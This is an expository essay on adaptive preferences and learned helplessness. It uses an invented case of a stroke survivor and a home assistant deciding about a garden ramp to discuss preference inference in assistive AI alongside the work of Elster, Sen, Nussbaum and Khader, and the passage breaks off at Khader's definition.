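# Adaptive preferences and learned helplessness: when inability looks like lack of interest

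## Why a person may never use an option

An adaptive preference is a preference that has changed because of what the person could or could not have. Learned helplessness is a failure to try to change a bad situation after earlier events that the person could not control. Philosophers and economists write mostly about adaptive preferences, and psychologists about learned helplessness, but researchers in both areas study people who have long been unable to do something. Some of these people stop trying to do it, and some stop wanting to. An observer who doesn't know this history may mistake their inaction for lack of interest. Doctors, care workers and governments have always risked making this mistake, and so do the designers of machines that learn what people want by watching them.

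In an invented case, Ruth has had a stroke. Three steps lead from her back door to the garden, and she has not gone down them for 100 days. A home assistant, a machine that can see, fetch and carry, helps her keep house. It can lay a portable ramp over the steps or put the ramp away. If Ruth has no interest in the garden, a ramp in the doorway is clutter and may feel like a daily reproach. If she would like to go out but cannot manage the steps, putting the ramp away keeps her out of the garden. The assistant's only evidence is 100 days of non-use, which here means not taking an option over a period, for whatever reason.

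### Why the assistant goes by what she does

An assistive AI acts on a person's behalf and has to find out what she wants in order to do it well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models this situation in its simplest form. A person knows her own preference and acts on it. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on both their actions and her preference. The assistant has no aims that compete with hers, so its only difficulty is that it doesn't know what she wants.

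She could tell the robot, but Patel and Chernova (2026) argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* that instructing a household robot in every action does not scale. Giving orders is work too, and people would rather a robot learned their habits by observation. In the most demanding kind of help they describe, nobody states a goal, and the robot infers what the person needs from the current state of the house and what has happened before. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Personalisation* that people need mental effort to choose the settings themselves, and that those who lack the time, expertise or confidence are at a disadvantage. That must describe many people newly home from hospital. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a system can often infer a user's unstated preferences from their behaviour and past interactions.

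The domestic robot in *PARAssist* (2026), for example, works from the user's actions over the past five minutes, her activities over the past seven days and her last five requests. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a running memory of one user's routine and uses it to judge when she needs help and with what. This is sensible for most household purposes, since someone who has made tea at four every day this week probably wants tea at four. But an activity that never happens leaves no routine to learn, so Ruth's garden would not appear in a seven-day window.

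### Four explanations for the same 100 days

Ruth could make no trips to the garden for any of four reasons. She may be able to manage the steps but not care to, because she likes the kitchen and the radio. She may long to be outside but be unable to get down. She may have recovered enough to get down without realising it, and never try because she is sure she would fall. Or she may have been unable to get down for weeks, and over that time the garden stopped mattering to her.

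Her habits before the stroke would be only weak evidence of what she wants now. If she gardened every day, she wanted to then, but she may have lost interest since.

Telling the explanations apart requires asking about four things, and the easiest to overlook is how much ability depends on surroundings. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use the word capability for what a person is really able to do or be, whether or not she does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because her nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. She doesn't vote, and neither does another woman who could vote but chooses to stay at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* compares a person who fasts with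 a person who starves. Their bodies may be in the same state, but only the one who fasts has chosen not to eat.

The World Health Organization's classification of disability makes a related distinction between capacity and performance. CDC's *The ICF* (2024), an overview on the US public-health agency's website, defines "capacity" as what someone can do in a standardised setting, often a clinical assessment, and "performance" as what she actually does in her usual setting. Buildings and products count as barriers or facilitators. Ruth might manage three steps in a clinic, with a rail and a physiotherapist, but be unable to get down three wet steps at home. The classification uses the gap between capacity and performance as a guide to what to change in a person's surroundings, which in Ruth's case might mean adding a rail or a ramp. The assistant, however, has a record only of performance,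 with no measure of capacity to compare it with.

A person may be able to use an option but believe that she cannot. An assistant can make the same mistake about her. Andriella and colleagues use the term "user model" for a robot's stored picture of a particular person, which may cover her abilities as well as her preferences and habits. They warn that such models may overestimate vulnerability and underestimate competence. If Ruth wrongly believes she cannot manage the steps and the assistant's model of her contains the same mistake, neither will correct the other.

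That leaves what she wants, which can mean two things. Her present want is what she wants now, under the restriction. Her counterfactual want is what she would want if the option were open and she knew it. She has to know, because a ramp that the assistant lays at night behind a drawn curtain opens the garden without changing anything for Ruth. The counterfactual also concerns Ruth as she is, after the stroke, with a way down. If she had never been ill, she might want to dig all afternoon, but that is little evidence of what she would enjoy now.

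| Why Ruth has not gone | Can she get down? | Does she believe she can? | Present want | Counterfactual want | Help the case calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not care to | Yes | Yes | No | No | None; the ramp can go away |
| She cannot | No | No | Yes | Yes | The ramp |
| She expects to fail | Yes | No | Yes, but she does not act on it | Yes | A safe attempt at the steps, with someone beside her |
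| She stopped wanting to because she could not | No, at least while the want was fading | No | No | Perhaps | Disputed: open the way and let her try it, or take her at her word |

People don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. Patel and Chernova model a person as weighing the value of a goal against the burdens of reaching it, including physical effort. Ruth might be able to get down the steps, but only with ten minutes' struggle and a fright, and decide that the garden isn't worth it. Strictly speaking, she is then able to go, and in one sense she doesn't want to. But her decision depends on how hard it is to get there, and a ramp would make it easier.

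One explanation can also turn into another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) sets out a framework in which people on average prefer activities that are easier for them, and ability and behaviour affect each other because practice builds skill. This can work in reverse for Ruth. She expects to fall, so she does not practise, and without practice she gets worse at steps until her expectation is correct. As going out becomes harder, the garden may also lose its appeal. Between day 10 and day 100, she may gradually go from expecting to fail to being unable to go and not wanting to.

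### Why asking her does not settle it

Asking works when a person doesn't use an option simply because they can't. If the assistant asks, "Would you like to go out?", the person may say, "I'd love to, but I can't do the steps," and the assistant can then lay the ramp.

Suppose instead that she could manage the steps but is sure she can't. She may sincerely give the same answer and get the same ramp. The ramp will let her reach the garden, but it won't correct her mistake about the steps. She may also just say no. A person who has given up on an outing can hear the question as "are we going?" and answer that instead. Her "no" is sincere, but it doesn't reveal that she still wants to go. Psychologists' work on learned helplessness is largely about people like her, who have given up on something they still care about.

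If she has stopped wanting to go, asking her fails for a different reason. She says she does not want to go, and this is true, so further questions about what she wants now will reveal nothing more. People often call this loss of desire sour grapes, after the fox in Aesop's fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they were not worth having.

The assistant could ask whether she would go if there were a ramp, but people are not especially good at predicting or explaining what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that the concerns people raised about AI help with their emails did not match the emails they preferred help with. One explanation it offers is that people give the reason that sounds respectable. Office email is very different from life after a stroke, so this shows only that such gaps occur. Still, it is easier to say "I've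 gone off gardening" than "I'm frightened of the steps".

Treating every "no" from a disabled person as a symptom is also dangerous, because it would leave Ruth no way to decline anything. She knows what it is like to live in her body, in that house, better than her assistant does and probably better than her doctor. The woman who never cared for gardens will also say "no, not really" in the same tone of voice, and the assistant will interpret both answers by the same rule.

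### Where the positions part

People who have thought about cases like Ruth's disagree about several things at once, and some of the disagreements are factual.

More days of non-use do not help explain why Ruth never uses an option, since all four explanations predict that day 101 will look like day 100. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that a home assistant should look at why it is unsure before it decides whether to act, ask or wait. It may have too little data about the person and be relying on what other people like, it may have plenty of data about someone whose choices really do vary, or a sensor may be temporarily unreliable. This improves on a single confidence score, but an assistant using the scheme could find very little to doubt in Ruth's case, because her record is long, all her own, and never varies. An and colleagues do not list inability as a source of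 uncertainty, although they allow that a person may decide on grounds the assistant cannot see. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already warned against inferring that what people choose most is what they value most. It remains unclear whether an assistant can do better by taking in other evidence, such as a hand on the back door or a long look out of the window, or by explicitly modelling what Ruth can and cannot do.

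A faded want may or may not come back once the obstacle is gone. If the assistant lays the ramp and Ruth is out among the beans within the week, what she wanted before was a poor guide to what she would want if she could get outside easily. If she stays in, the result is harder to interpret, because the want may be gone for good, may need more than a week to return, or may never have existed. Whether laying a ramp and watching is a fair test depends on how often wants return and how soon.

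Help can also change the behaviour it is based on. Andriella and colleagues describe a loop in which a robot treats a person according to its model of her, she adjusts to the treatment, and her adjusted behaviour then confirms the model. This could happen to Ruth whether the assistant helps too little or too much. If it puts the ramp away because she never goes out, she will continue to stay in, and the record will keep seeming to justify the decision. If it lays the ramp when she could have relearned the steps, she may never relearn them. Andriella and colleagues list loss of confidence and learned helplessness among the dangers of too much assistance. Formal models of assistance can leave such effects out. In the one that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, a person's preferences may shift over time, but the whole sequence is fixed before the interaction starts, so nothing the assistant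 does can change what she comes to want. They adopt this restriction because they proved that without it there are fundamental limits on learning to help optimally. However, it excludes cases like Ruth losing her wish to go out because the assistant put the ramp away.

The last disagreement would remain even if all the facts were known. Suppose it were certain that Ruth does not want to use the garden now but would want to if there were a ramp. People could still disagree about which preference the assistant should serve. On one view, it should serve her present preference because that is the only one she has, and she would have the other only if her circumstances changed. On another, three steps produced her present preference, so deferring to it would let the obstacle determine what she is offered. Part of the disagreement is about what makes an adapted preference suspect. The Stanford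 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preference formation as an unconscious accommodation to oppressive social conditions. A stroke and three steps are not obviously oppression, so Ruth's lost interest might not qualify under that description. The broader definition, any preference that has changed because of what the person could or could not have, includes hers. It also includes that of a retired footballer who has come to prefer bowls, and hardly anyone thinks he needs help.

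## Elster: wants that shrink to fit what is possible

The retired footballer and Ruth may both have stopped wanting something they can no longer do. Anyone who worries about her but not about him needs to explain how the two cases differ. The most influential attempt is by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster was writing about how to judge a society, and he asked why people's wants should decide which social arrangement is best when the existing one may already have shaped those wants.

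### How an unreachable want fades

Wanting many things that one can't get is very hard to live with. When a person can't relieve the tension by getting what she wants, she comes to value it less, without deciding to or noticing, until her wants no longer conflict with what she can have. Elster suggests that this may be a case of what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring conflicting attitudes into line because the conflict is uncomfortable. Elster attributes the change to a drive, something closer to a reflex than to a wish. He offers this as plausible psychology and reports no experiment of his own.

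On day 10, looking out at her beans upsets Ruth. By day 60, she has turned her chair round and mostly remembers the weeding. By day 100, she would say she was never much of an outdoor person. She sees each of these thoughts as an opinion about gardens, unrelated to the steps.

Elster says that people usually adapt by belittling what is out of reach, and less often by finding new merit in what they have. He also says they tend to adapt too far and end up wanting less than they could get. Ruth might lose interest in the window box too, although she can reach it from her chair. An assistant that noticed dead geraniums in the box would probably take them as further evidence that she isn't interested in plants.

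### What else can bring wants into line

A person's wants can come to match her options in other ways, and Elster thinks that several of them are harmless.

Ruth may have learned something. Elster takes up Sen's example of a farm labourer who would rather stay in the country on a low wage than move to a factory. If he moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like or resigned himself to it. Elster would tell these apart by what happens if the man goes back. A preference based on learning should last, while an adapted one should reverse. He admits this is only a rough guide, because addictions can also be irreversible and people sometimes unlearn things by learning more. Ruth's 100 days indoors could have taught her that she likes the radio more than she expected, but not what the garden is like with a weak leg, because she hasn't been in it.

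In precommitment, people start with a preference and then restrict their own options to protect it. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. If Ruth had asked her son to block the back door because she kept slipping out to smoke, 100 days without using it would mean her plan was working. Elster notes that the order can become less clear over time, since people who build a barrier to protect a preference may later keep the preference only because of the barrier.

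Manipulation requires someone else to shape a person's wants on purpose. Ruth's daughter, terrified of another fall, might spend the winter remarking on how cold and muddy it is outside. Elster distinguishes this from adaptation, even when a person's contentment benefits others. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can cause this deliberately. The subjects want less because they find frustration intolerable. Similarly, Ruth's resignation may spare her family much worry even if nobody encouraged it.

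Adaptation is harder to distinguish from a change in beliefs. A man who misses a promotion can tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or that the top job isn't worth having. In the first case he is wrong about the facts. In the second he has changed what he values, and only this is adaptation in Elster's sense. The fox in La Fontaine's French version of the fable is an awkward example, because he says that the grapes are too green, which is a claim about the grapes. For Ruth, the difference would be between saying "the slugs will have had everything" and saying "I don't care for gardens". Anyone can check the first from the back door, but nobody can check the second.

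The last process is character planning, Elster's term for deliberately shaping one's own wants. The person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want something else. She acts on a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. Stoics and Buddhists recommended this. The man without his promotion does it if he rebuilds his life around the free time his lesser job leaves him. Ruth does it if she decides that she won't spend her life looking at three steps, and hangs a bird feeder outside the kitchen window. Elster thinks planners mostly raise the value of what they can reach, which leaves them happier than lowering the value of what they can't. He also thinks they can remain autonomous, meaning roughly that their wants are still their own. If the footballer took up bowls in this deliberate way, his new interest is no cause for concern.

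### Why satisfied wants cannot justify a restriction

The utilitarians Elster criticises judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. His exclusion caused his indifference, so his indifference can't justify the exclusion. If people's wants follow the options actually open to them, which economists call the feasible set, they may be as satisfied with a poor set as with a rich one, so their satisfaction is no evidence that the set is good.

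Elster applies this to the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people in the old villages preferred village life, and that industry then raised their incomes but raised their hopes faster, leaving them more frustrated than before but unwilling to go back. Ruth's case could follow the same pattern. Suppose that a ramp revives her interest in the garden but lets her out only on dry days, and that a covered path, which nobody has offered to build, would let her out in any weather. The numbers below are invented and represent how satisfied she would be.

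| Ruth's wants | No ramp | Ramp | Covered path |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are after 100 days indoors | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| As they would be once she had the ramp | 3 | 6 | 7 |

An ordinal utilitarian uses only the order of a person's preferences. He can't give advice here, because Ruth's indoor wants rank "no ramp" first and her revived wants rank it last. A cardinal utilitarian also compares amounts of welfare. Ruth is at 8 with no ramp and her present wants, and would be at 6 with a ramp and revived wants, so he concludes that the ramp should stay in the cupboard. Elster finds this unacceptable because he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He also points out that nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

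A utilitarian could reply that only the preferences of someone who has tried both ways of living should count, because those preferences are informed. Elster accepts this when people have learned something. But if Ruth's wants change back and forth with her situation, she would sincerely give opposite answers at different times, even after trying both.

Another reply is that some frustration comes from unrealistic hopes and shouldn't count. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study that Elster discusses, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The soldiers may have expected too much, or their chances may have become good enough for them to start wanting promotion again, which Elster calls a release from adaptive preferences. He concedes that the two kinds of frustration are hard to tell apart because hopes and wants influence each other,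 and he leaves this as a gap in his argument.

Even without the gap, the argument removes only one reason for putting the ramp away, which is that Ruth is content. It doesn't show that she would use the ramp, let alone that anyone should press her to.

### Free to do otherwise

To apply any of this, one has to know which wants are adapted. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster suggests that autonomy is to desires what judgement is to beliefs, but he never manages to define autonomy. In the essay he settles for a way to rule out one kind of non-autonomous want. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped her want, though other disreputable causes may have. He adds that if she wants many things she can't have, this is a weaker sign that her wants do not in general shrink to fit her options.

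If Ruth can manage the steps and knows it, she is free both to go out and to stay in, and her wish to stay in passes the test. If she can't manage them but still longs to go out, her lack of options has not shrunk what she wants. The same is true if she longs to go and could get down the steps, but is sure she would fall. If she stopped wanting to go out because she couldn't, she now wants to stay in and has no alternative, so her want does not pass, as Elster's argument requires.

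But a woman who never cared for gardens and also can't manage the steps would fail Elster's test too, because she has no alternative to staying in. The steps didn't cause her indifference. Passing the test can clear a preference of suspicion, but failing it doesn't show that the preference is adaptive. Among people who can't manage the steps, the test doesn't distinguish those who never cared from those who stopped caring.

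If someone laid the ramp and showed it to Ruth, she would be free to do otherwise. If she then stayed in, her want to stay in would seem to pass Elster's test, but on day 101 that result would be too generous, because a want that formed over 100 days may outlast its cause for a while. Elster cites Aristotle's view that to blame or excuse an action, we need to know whether the person had a choice earlier as well as whether she has one now, and the same caution should apply to wants.

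Elster also tentatively proposes a condition on how a person's preferences may change when her feasible options change. If she strictly prefers x to y before the change, she should not strictly prefer y to x afterwards. A preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference. When the fox gives up on grapes, he has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries.

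Suppose Ruth used to prefer an afternoon in the garden to an afternoon with the radio. She meets the condition if she no longer minds which, but breaks it if she now prefers the radio. After her stroke, though, an afternoon in the garden may also mean pain and cold hands, which would give her a good reason to change her ranking even without the steps. Her opinions about things that are equally out of reach would be more telling. If she always preferred roses to dahlias and now prefers dahlias, the steps give her no reason for the change.

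### Objections to judging wants by their origin

Several critics think Elster is too hard on adaptation. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues that people can adjust their desires to what they can achieve and still be autonomous and rational. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, locates the fox's irrationality in his belief that the grapes are sour, for which he has no evidence. If he had merely stopped wanting them, he would have spared himself some misery without making a mistake. On this view, a want formed under constraint can be well founded, and Ruth may be right to stop wanting an outing she can't have.

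Elster's account of wishful thinking suggests an answer. A man may have excellent evidence that he is about to be promoted, yet believe it only because he wants it to be true, and he would have believed it without the evidence. Similarly, Ruth may have good reasons to give up the garden that played no part in her giving it up. The difference would matter in practice if those reasons went away. When the ramp arrived, someone who knew she had given up the garden because of the steps would have cause to reconsider, but someone who thought she had simply lost interest in gardening would not.

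This answer depends on telling deliberate from unnoticed adaptation, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never does this successfully. Elster sometimes calls adaptation causal and character planning intentional, but conscious plans have causes too. Sometimes he contrasts unconscious with conscious change, but an appetite for dinner is no worse for arising without conscious effort. At other times he attributes adaptation to drives and character planning to second-order desires. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife brought up to want to be obedient suppresses her wish not to do the washing-up. Her second-order desire prevails, but it may itself be an adaptation to the few options open to her.

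Colburn proposes that adaptation works by covert influence. An influence is covert if it could not explain the want unless it stayed hidden from the person. He compares this to subliminal advertisements that make a cinema audience crave ice cream. If the audience knew that the advertisements were the only reason for their craving, they could not go on thinking that they wanted ice cream on its merits. This suggests telling Ruth that the steps may have put her off the garden. She might be taken aback, or she might say "I dare say they did, and I'm happier for it", in which case she has a reason of her own from then on, whatever she had before. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on covert influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with wants that arise covertly. Colburn says that his proposal depends entirely on his idea of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable.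 A hidden cause would matter much less to someone who cares mainly about whether Ruth is well and content.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the resulting preferences instead of the process that formed them. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and that sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, someone with sour grapes changes her ranking of particular things without changing the reasons that would normally support it. Ruth might go off her own garden while still envying the neighbour's and telling visitors that fresh air does people good. An observer could at least look for this kind of inconsistency. But Colburn agrees with the philosopher David Zimmerman that a test based on the content of preferences misses important kinds of adaptation. If Ruth had also gone off fresh air and the neighbour's roses, her preferences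 would be coherent, but she might still have adapted.

The line between adaptation and planning may not be sharp in practice either. Breakey mentions people who burn old photographs or tell themselves to make the best of it. They do this on purpose, though it is far from a Stoic's training, and he sees no reason to deny that the resulting wants are theirs. Elster accepts that, in general, one can tell adaptation from planning only by examining how the want formed.

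Even if an observer could establish that a want had a bad origin, Breakey doubts that this would settle much. He imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood in the hope of making a fortune. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm. He also reports a test by Bruckner, under which a want passes if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she acquired it. Ruth's want would pass if she thought about her life indoors and stood by it. Other writers defend adapted wants more broadly as the person's own.

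Elster can grant most of this, because his argument concerns what a want can justify. Amy's love of tennis is a good reason to let her play, but it doesn't excuse her parents. Breakey similarly thinks adapted wants give people good reasons to consent to or refuse what is done to them, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities others should get. So the assistant shouldn't wheel Ruth outside if she says no, though her refusal is not a reason to deny other stroke patients ramps. A ramp for Ruth herself is a harder case. The house is hers, but the assistant would also be deciding which options she will have next month, when she may want something else.

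Enoch (2020) takes a narrower view in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, arguing that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when unjust conditions have shaped them in the relevant way. The stroke would not count as an unjust condition, but a landlord's refusal to fit a handrail might. Whether Ruth's want is suspect could then depend on who was responsible for the steps, even if it had faded the same way in either case.

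### What an observer would have to find out

To apply Elster's account to Ruth, an observer needs to know whether she wanted the garden while she could still reach it, whether the want faded before or after she could no longer manage the steps, and what else happened in between, such as a deliberate decision, a new pleasure indoors or a daughter's discouraging remarks. Two women with the same wants today can have different histories, so Elster concludes that "ethics needs history". No formula replaces this history. According to *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, the formal theories of preference change that logicians had proposed did not adequately account for adaptive preferences.

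Elster considers an easier substitute, keeping a record of what a person has preferred over time. If her preferences changed whenever her options did, we might suspect that she was adapting. He calls this crude, since a person may adapt at one time and not at another. It also requires her options to vary. The assistant's record of Ruth begins after the stroke, and the steps have been the same for all 100 days.

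## Sen, Nussbaum and Khader: deprivation that people no longer object to

Elster's account depends on knowing how a want formed, and there is often no record of this. Amartya Sen starts from what a person can actually do and be, which an observer can often find out without that history. If Ruth cannot get down the steps, she cannot go out by her back door, whether she longs for the garden, has forgotten it or never liked it. How content she is with this is a separate question.

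### Realistic desires

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, criticizes welfarism, the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on people's utility, usually understood as their happiness or how far they get what they want. Deprived people may have grown used to inequality, may not know that anything could change, or may have lost hope that it will. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small pleasures and to want only what seems possible, because wanting more would bring constant disappointment. But the better they cope, the less of their deprivation shows up in a measure of happiness or satisfied desire.

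In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, on LibreTexts, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes an earlier version of Sen's argument that someone ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still be happy after learning to have "realistic" desires. Elster thinks something has gone wrong in a person whose wants shrink without her noticing, but Sen doesn't object to the coping itself. When Ruth takes pleasure in a robin on the windowsill, she is managing well, but a visitor would be wrong to conclude from her good mood that she has everything she needs.

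Sen disagrees with some writers on India who doubted that the idea of personal welfare is usable everywhere. They said that a typical rural woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or describe how her family is doing. Sen takes this observation seriously, but he replies that women differ in how they see themselves, and that politics or paid work can change their view quickly. Hunger and illness also harm a woman whether or not she is inclined to discuss her welfare. And if she thinks only of the family when food or medicine is short, her attitude helps to keep the shares unequal. He calls it a serious error to treat the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

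Sen therefore looks for evidence that doesn't depend on whether anyone complains or on what women have learned to expect. Women seem to outlive men where both get similar food and medical care. When he was writing, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while developing countries as a whole had 97. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women with Africa's ratio of women to men. He admits that these figures are crude, and they can't show how any particular woman died.

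### The widows near Calcutta

The best-known evidence for Sen's argument is a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, which asked people near Calcutta about their health a year after famine struck Bengal. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tend to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concludes that they had quietly accepted their deprivation, and that a utilitarian who relied on their answers would be endorsing the distortion in them.

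Resignation among the widows may not explain all of this enormous gap. Nussbaum adds that privileged people get used to being looked after and may be unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone. Some of the widowers may have been missing their wives' care. A widow may also have thought it unwise to complain to a stranger from an institute. The comparison also relies on what is generally true of widows, not on a medical examination of the women who answered.

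Also, the survey asked about health, not wants. A woman who wrongly thinks she is well has a false belief, which Elster would distinguish from a changed desire. The distinction matters less for Sen's purpose, because either way she won't ask for a doctor. Ruth might likewise tell a nurse that she gets about fine because she no longer thinks of the garden as somewhere to go.

Nussbaum points out that Sen's cases differ from Elster's in another way. Elster's fox wanted the grapes before giving them up, but Sen includes people who have gone without something all their lives and never wanted it. A woman who has used a wheelchair since birth, in a house where every door has a step, may be uninterested in gardens because she never had the chance to become interested. However, all of Sen's examples involve basic goods such as food and health, so he doesn't need to consider people who give up hopes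 of stardom.

He also thinks that deprivation matters apart from any unhappiness it causes. Nussbaum quotes him as saying that when someone cannot get enough food, or cannot lead a normal life because of a handicap, the failure is important in itself. If a pill made Ruth perfectly happy to stay indoors, she would still be unable to go out.

### What it costs to ask for little

Sen thinks people's perceptions have a large effect on their welfare, even though he doesn't trust them as a guide to it. He describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict. Its members all gain by living together, but they have to settle who does the work, who eats what and who decides. He thinks a person tends to do worse if she would be badly off were the household to break up, if she attaches little value to her own well-being, or if the others think she contributes little. He doesn't say how much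 each of these three factors matters. As evidence for the third, he notes that sex disparities are sharper in the parts of India where women do little paid work outside the home. Haryana and Punjab had 0.87 and 0.88 women for every man, while Kerala, where women earn more outside the home, had 1.03.

A bad outcome also weakens a person's position the next time, which Sen calls "feedback transmission". A woman who stays at home gains no training or earnings, so she has less to fall back on.

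He was writing about women in poor countries, but all three influences could work against Ruth. She would be in trouble without her family's help, she thinks of herself as a burden, and she no longer earns or cooks. Suppose the family can afford one improvement to the house, and Ruth says not to bother about the steps. They buy a chest freezer, which only fits beside the back door. The garden is now harder to reach, partly because Ruth wanted so little. The following spring, a ramp would mean moving the freezer as well, so she is even less likely to mention it.

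### Vasanti, Jayamma and the village without clean water

Martha Nussbaum's examples come largely from women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also that a married woman had to put up with them. It didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

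Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest about either, because she thought that was how things were. She stood up for herself in other matters, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity. Someone who is resigned to one problem may still object to others, so Ruth's complaints about cold tea would not prove that she'd complain about the steps.

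In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, so judged by their satisfaction alone, the programme had made things worse.

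Nussbaum finds two steps in these stories. A woman has to see that her situation is bad and that she has a right to a better one. Vasanti had taken the first step while still living with her husband. Jayamma and the village women had to take both. Ruth, like Vasanti then, could easily have taken only the first step. She may hate being stuck indoors but think of it as what happens to people after a stroke, so she would say no if someone asked whether she had any complaints.

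### Why Nussbaum relies on a list

People often give up wants, usually without harm. Nussbaum mentions children who would like to fly like birds, and her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. These wants faded without deliberate effort because the people who had them couldn't satisfy them, so Elster's account seems to condemn the change. Nussbaum thinks such changes are often good. Jayamma's case worries her because Jayamma stopped expecting something to which people have a right. That judgment requires a view about what people have a right to.

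Several economists and philosophers have tried to avoid taking a view of how people ought to live by correcting people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguishes the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum replies that the last condition isn't neutral. To meet it, Vasanti would have had to be free of fear and convinced of her own worth, and requiring this already involves a view of how a woman ought to live.

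The philosopher Richard Brandt proposes "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts the facts repeatedly and vividly, without anyone using evaluative language or authority to influence her. He considers a desire rational if it would survive this process. Brandt expects the process to remove, among other things, aversions that people learned from their culture and would not have acquired by experience. Nussbaum objects that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and care about the poor, and that a procedure without values could not keep these attitudes while removing the others.

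She makes the same point with an example from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Gujarat. Its members watch videos of women like themselves doing new and daring things, and gain the confidence to try. Videos can also teach women to stay in the house and accept violence. Both kinds change what women want, so calling only the first kind progress depends on a view of what is good for them.

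Identifying Ruth's counterfactual want takes less correction than Harsanyi requires, because only her options and what she knows about them are changed. Any fear or low opinion of herself that she picked up over 100 days would remain. To remove these too, an observer would have to decide how confident a woman with a weak leg ought to be.

Nussbaum openly states her view of the good as a list of central capabilities, including political liberties, bodily integrity and the ability to hold property on equal terms with men. According to Ratti and Graves (2025) in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, the list has ten items and governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each, but it is unclear where the threshold lies. When a society chooses its basic principles, Nussbaum would count a habitual preference to have one of these capabilities but not an equally habitual preference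 to go without it.

This looks like deciding the answer in advance, and Nussbaum gives desire a supporting role partly to meet that worry. She wants well-informed people from many cultures to agree on the list, free from intimidation. She also observes that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to a violent husband, do not want to go back. By Elster's rough guide, a lasting change is more like learning than adaptation. This evidence is encouraging, but many of the women she describes belonged to self-help groups, and she concedes that choosing their stories gives her account an optimistic slant.

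### Does a garden belong on it?

Nussbaum is least sure about the item on her list that is closest to Ruth's garden, the ability to live in a fruitful relationship with animals and the world of nature. It was not in her first draft. Scandinavian participants in the project insisted that no life could be truly human without it. Some participants from South Asia had never thought it very important, actively disliked animals, and considered it a romantic addition when people were suffering. Nussbaum still favours keeping it, but she sees no international agreement about it.

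She adds that people seem able to get used to living with or without nature. Women who have learned to read don't want to become illiterate again, but someone who moves to the city may stop missing the fields, and may come to love them again if she moves back. So if Ruth's interest in her garden came and went with the ramp, it would not be the kind of want that supports an item on Nussbaum's list.

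But the steps may keep Ruth from more than gardening. Nussbaum lists mobility, along with food, security and health, among the desires that culture can blunt but not remove. If the back door is Ruth's only way outdoors, she needs the ramp to get out at all, and her claim to it is much stronger. If the front door is level and she goes to the shops every day, the ramp would only give her access to the garden. An observer could find out which is the case by walking round the house, without asking Ruth how she feels.

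### Khader's three conditions

The philosopher Serene Khader also thinks that one can't identify adaptive preferences without some idea of a good life, but hers covers only the basics, which different cultures agree on more readily. Her 2011 definition, which Robeyns quotes, has three requirements: the preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under good conditions.

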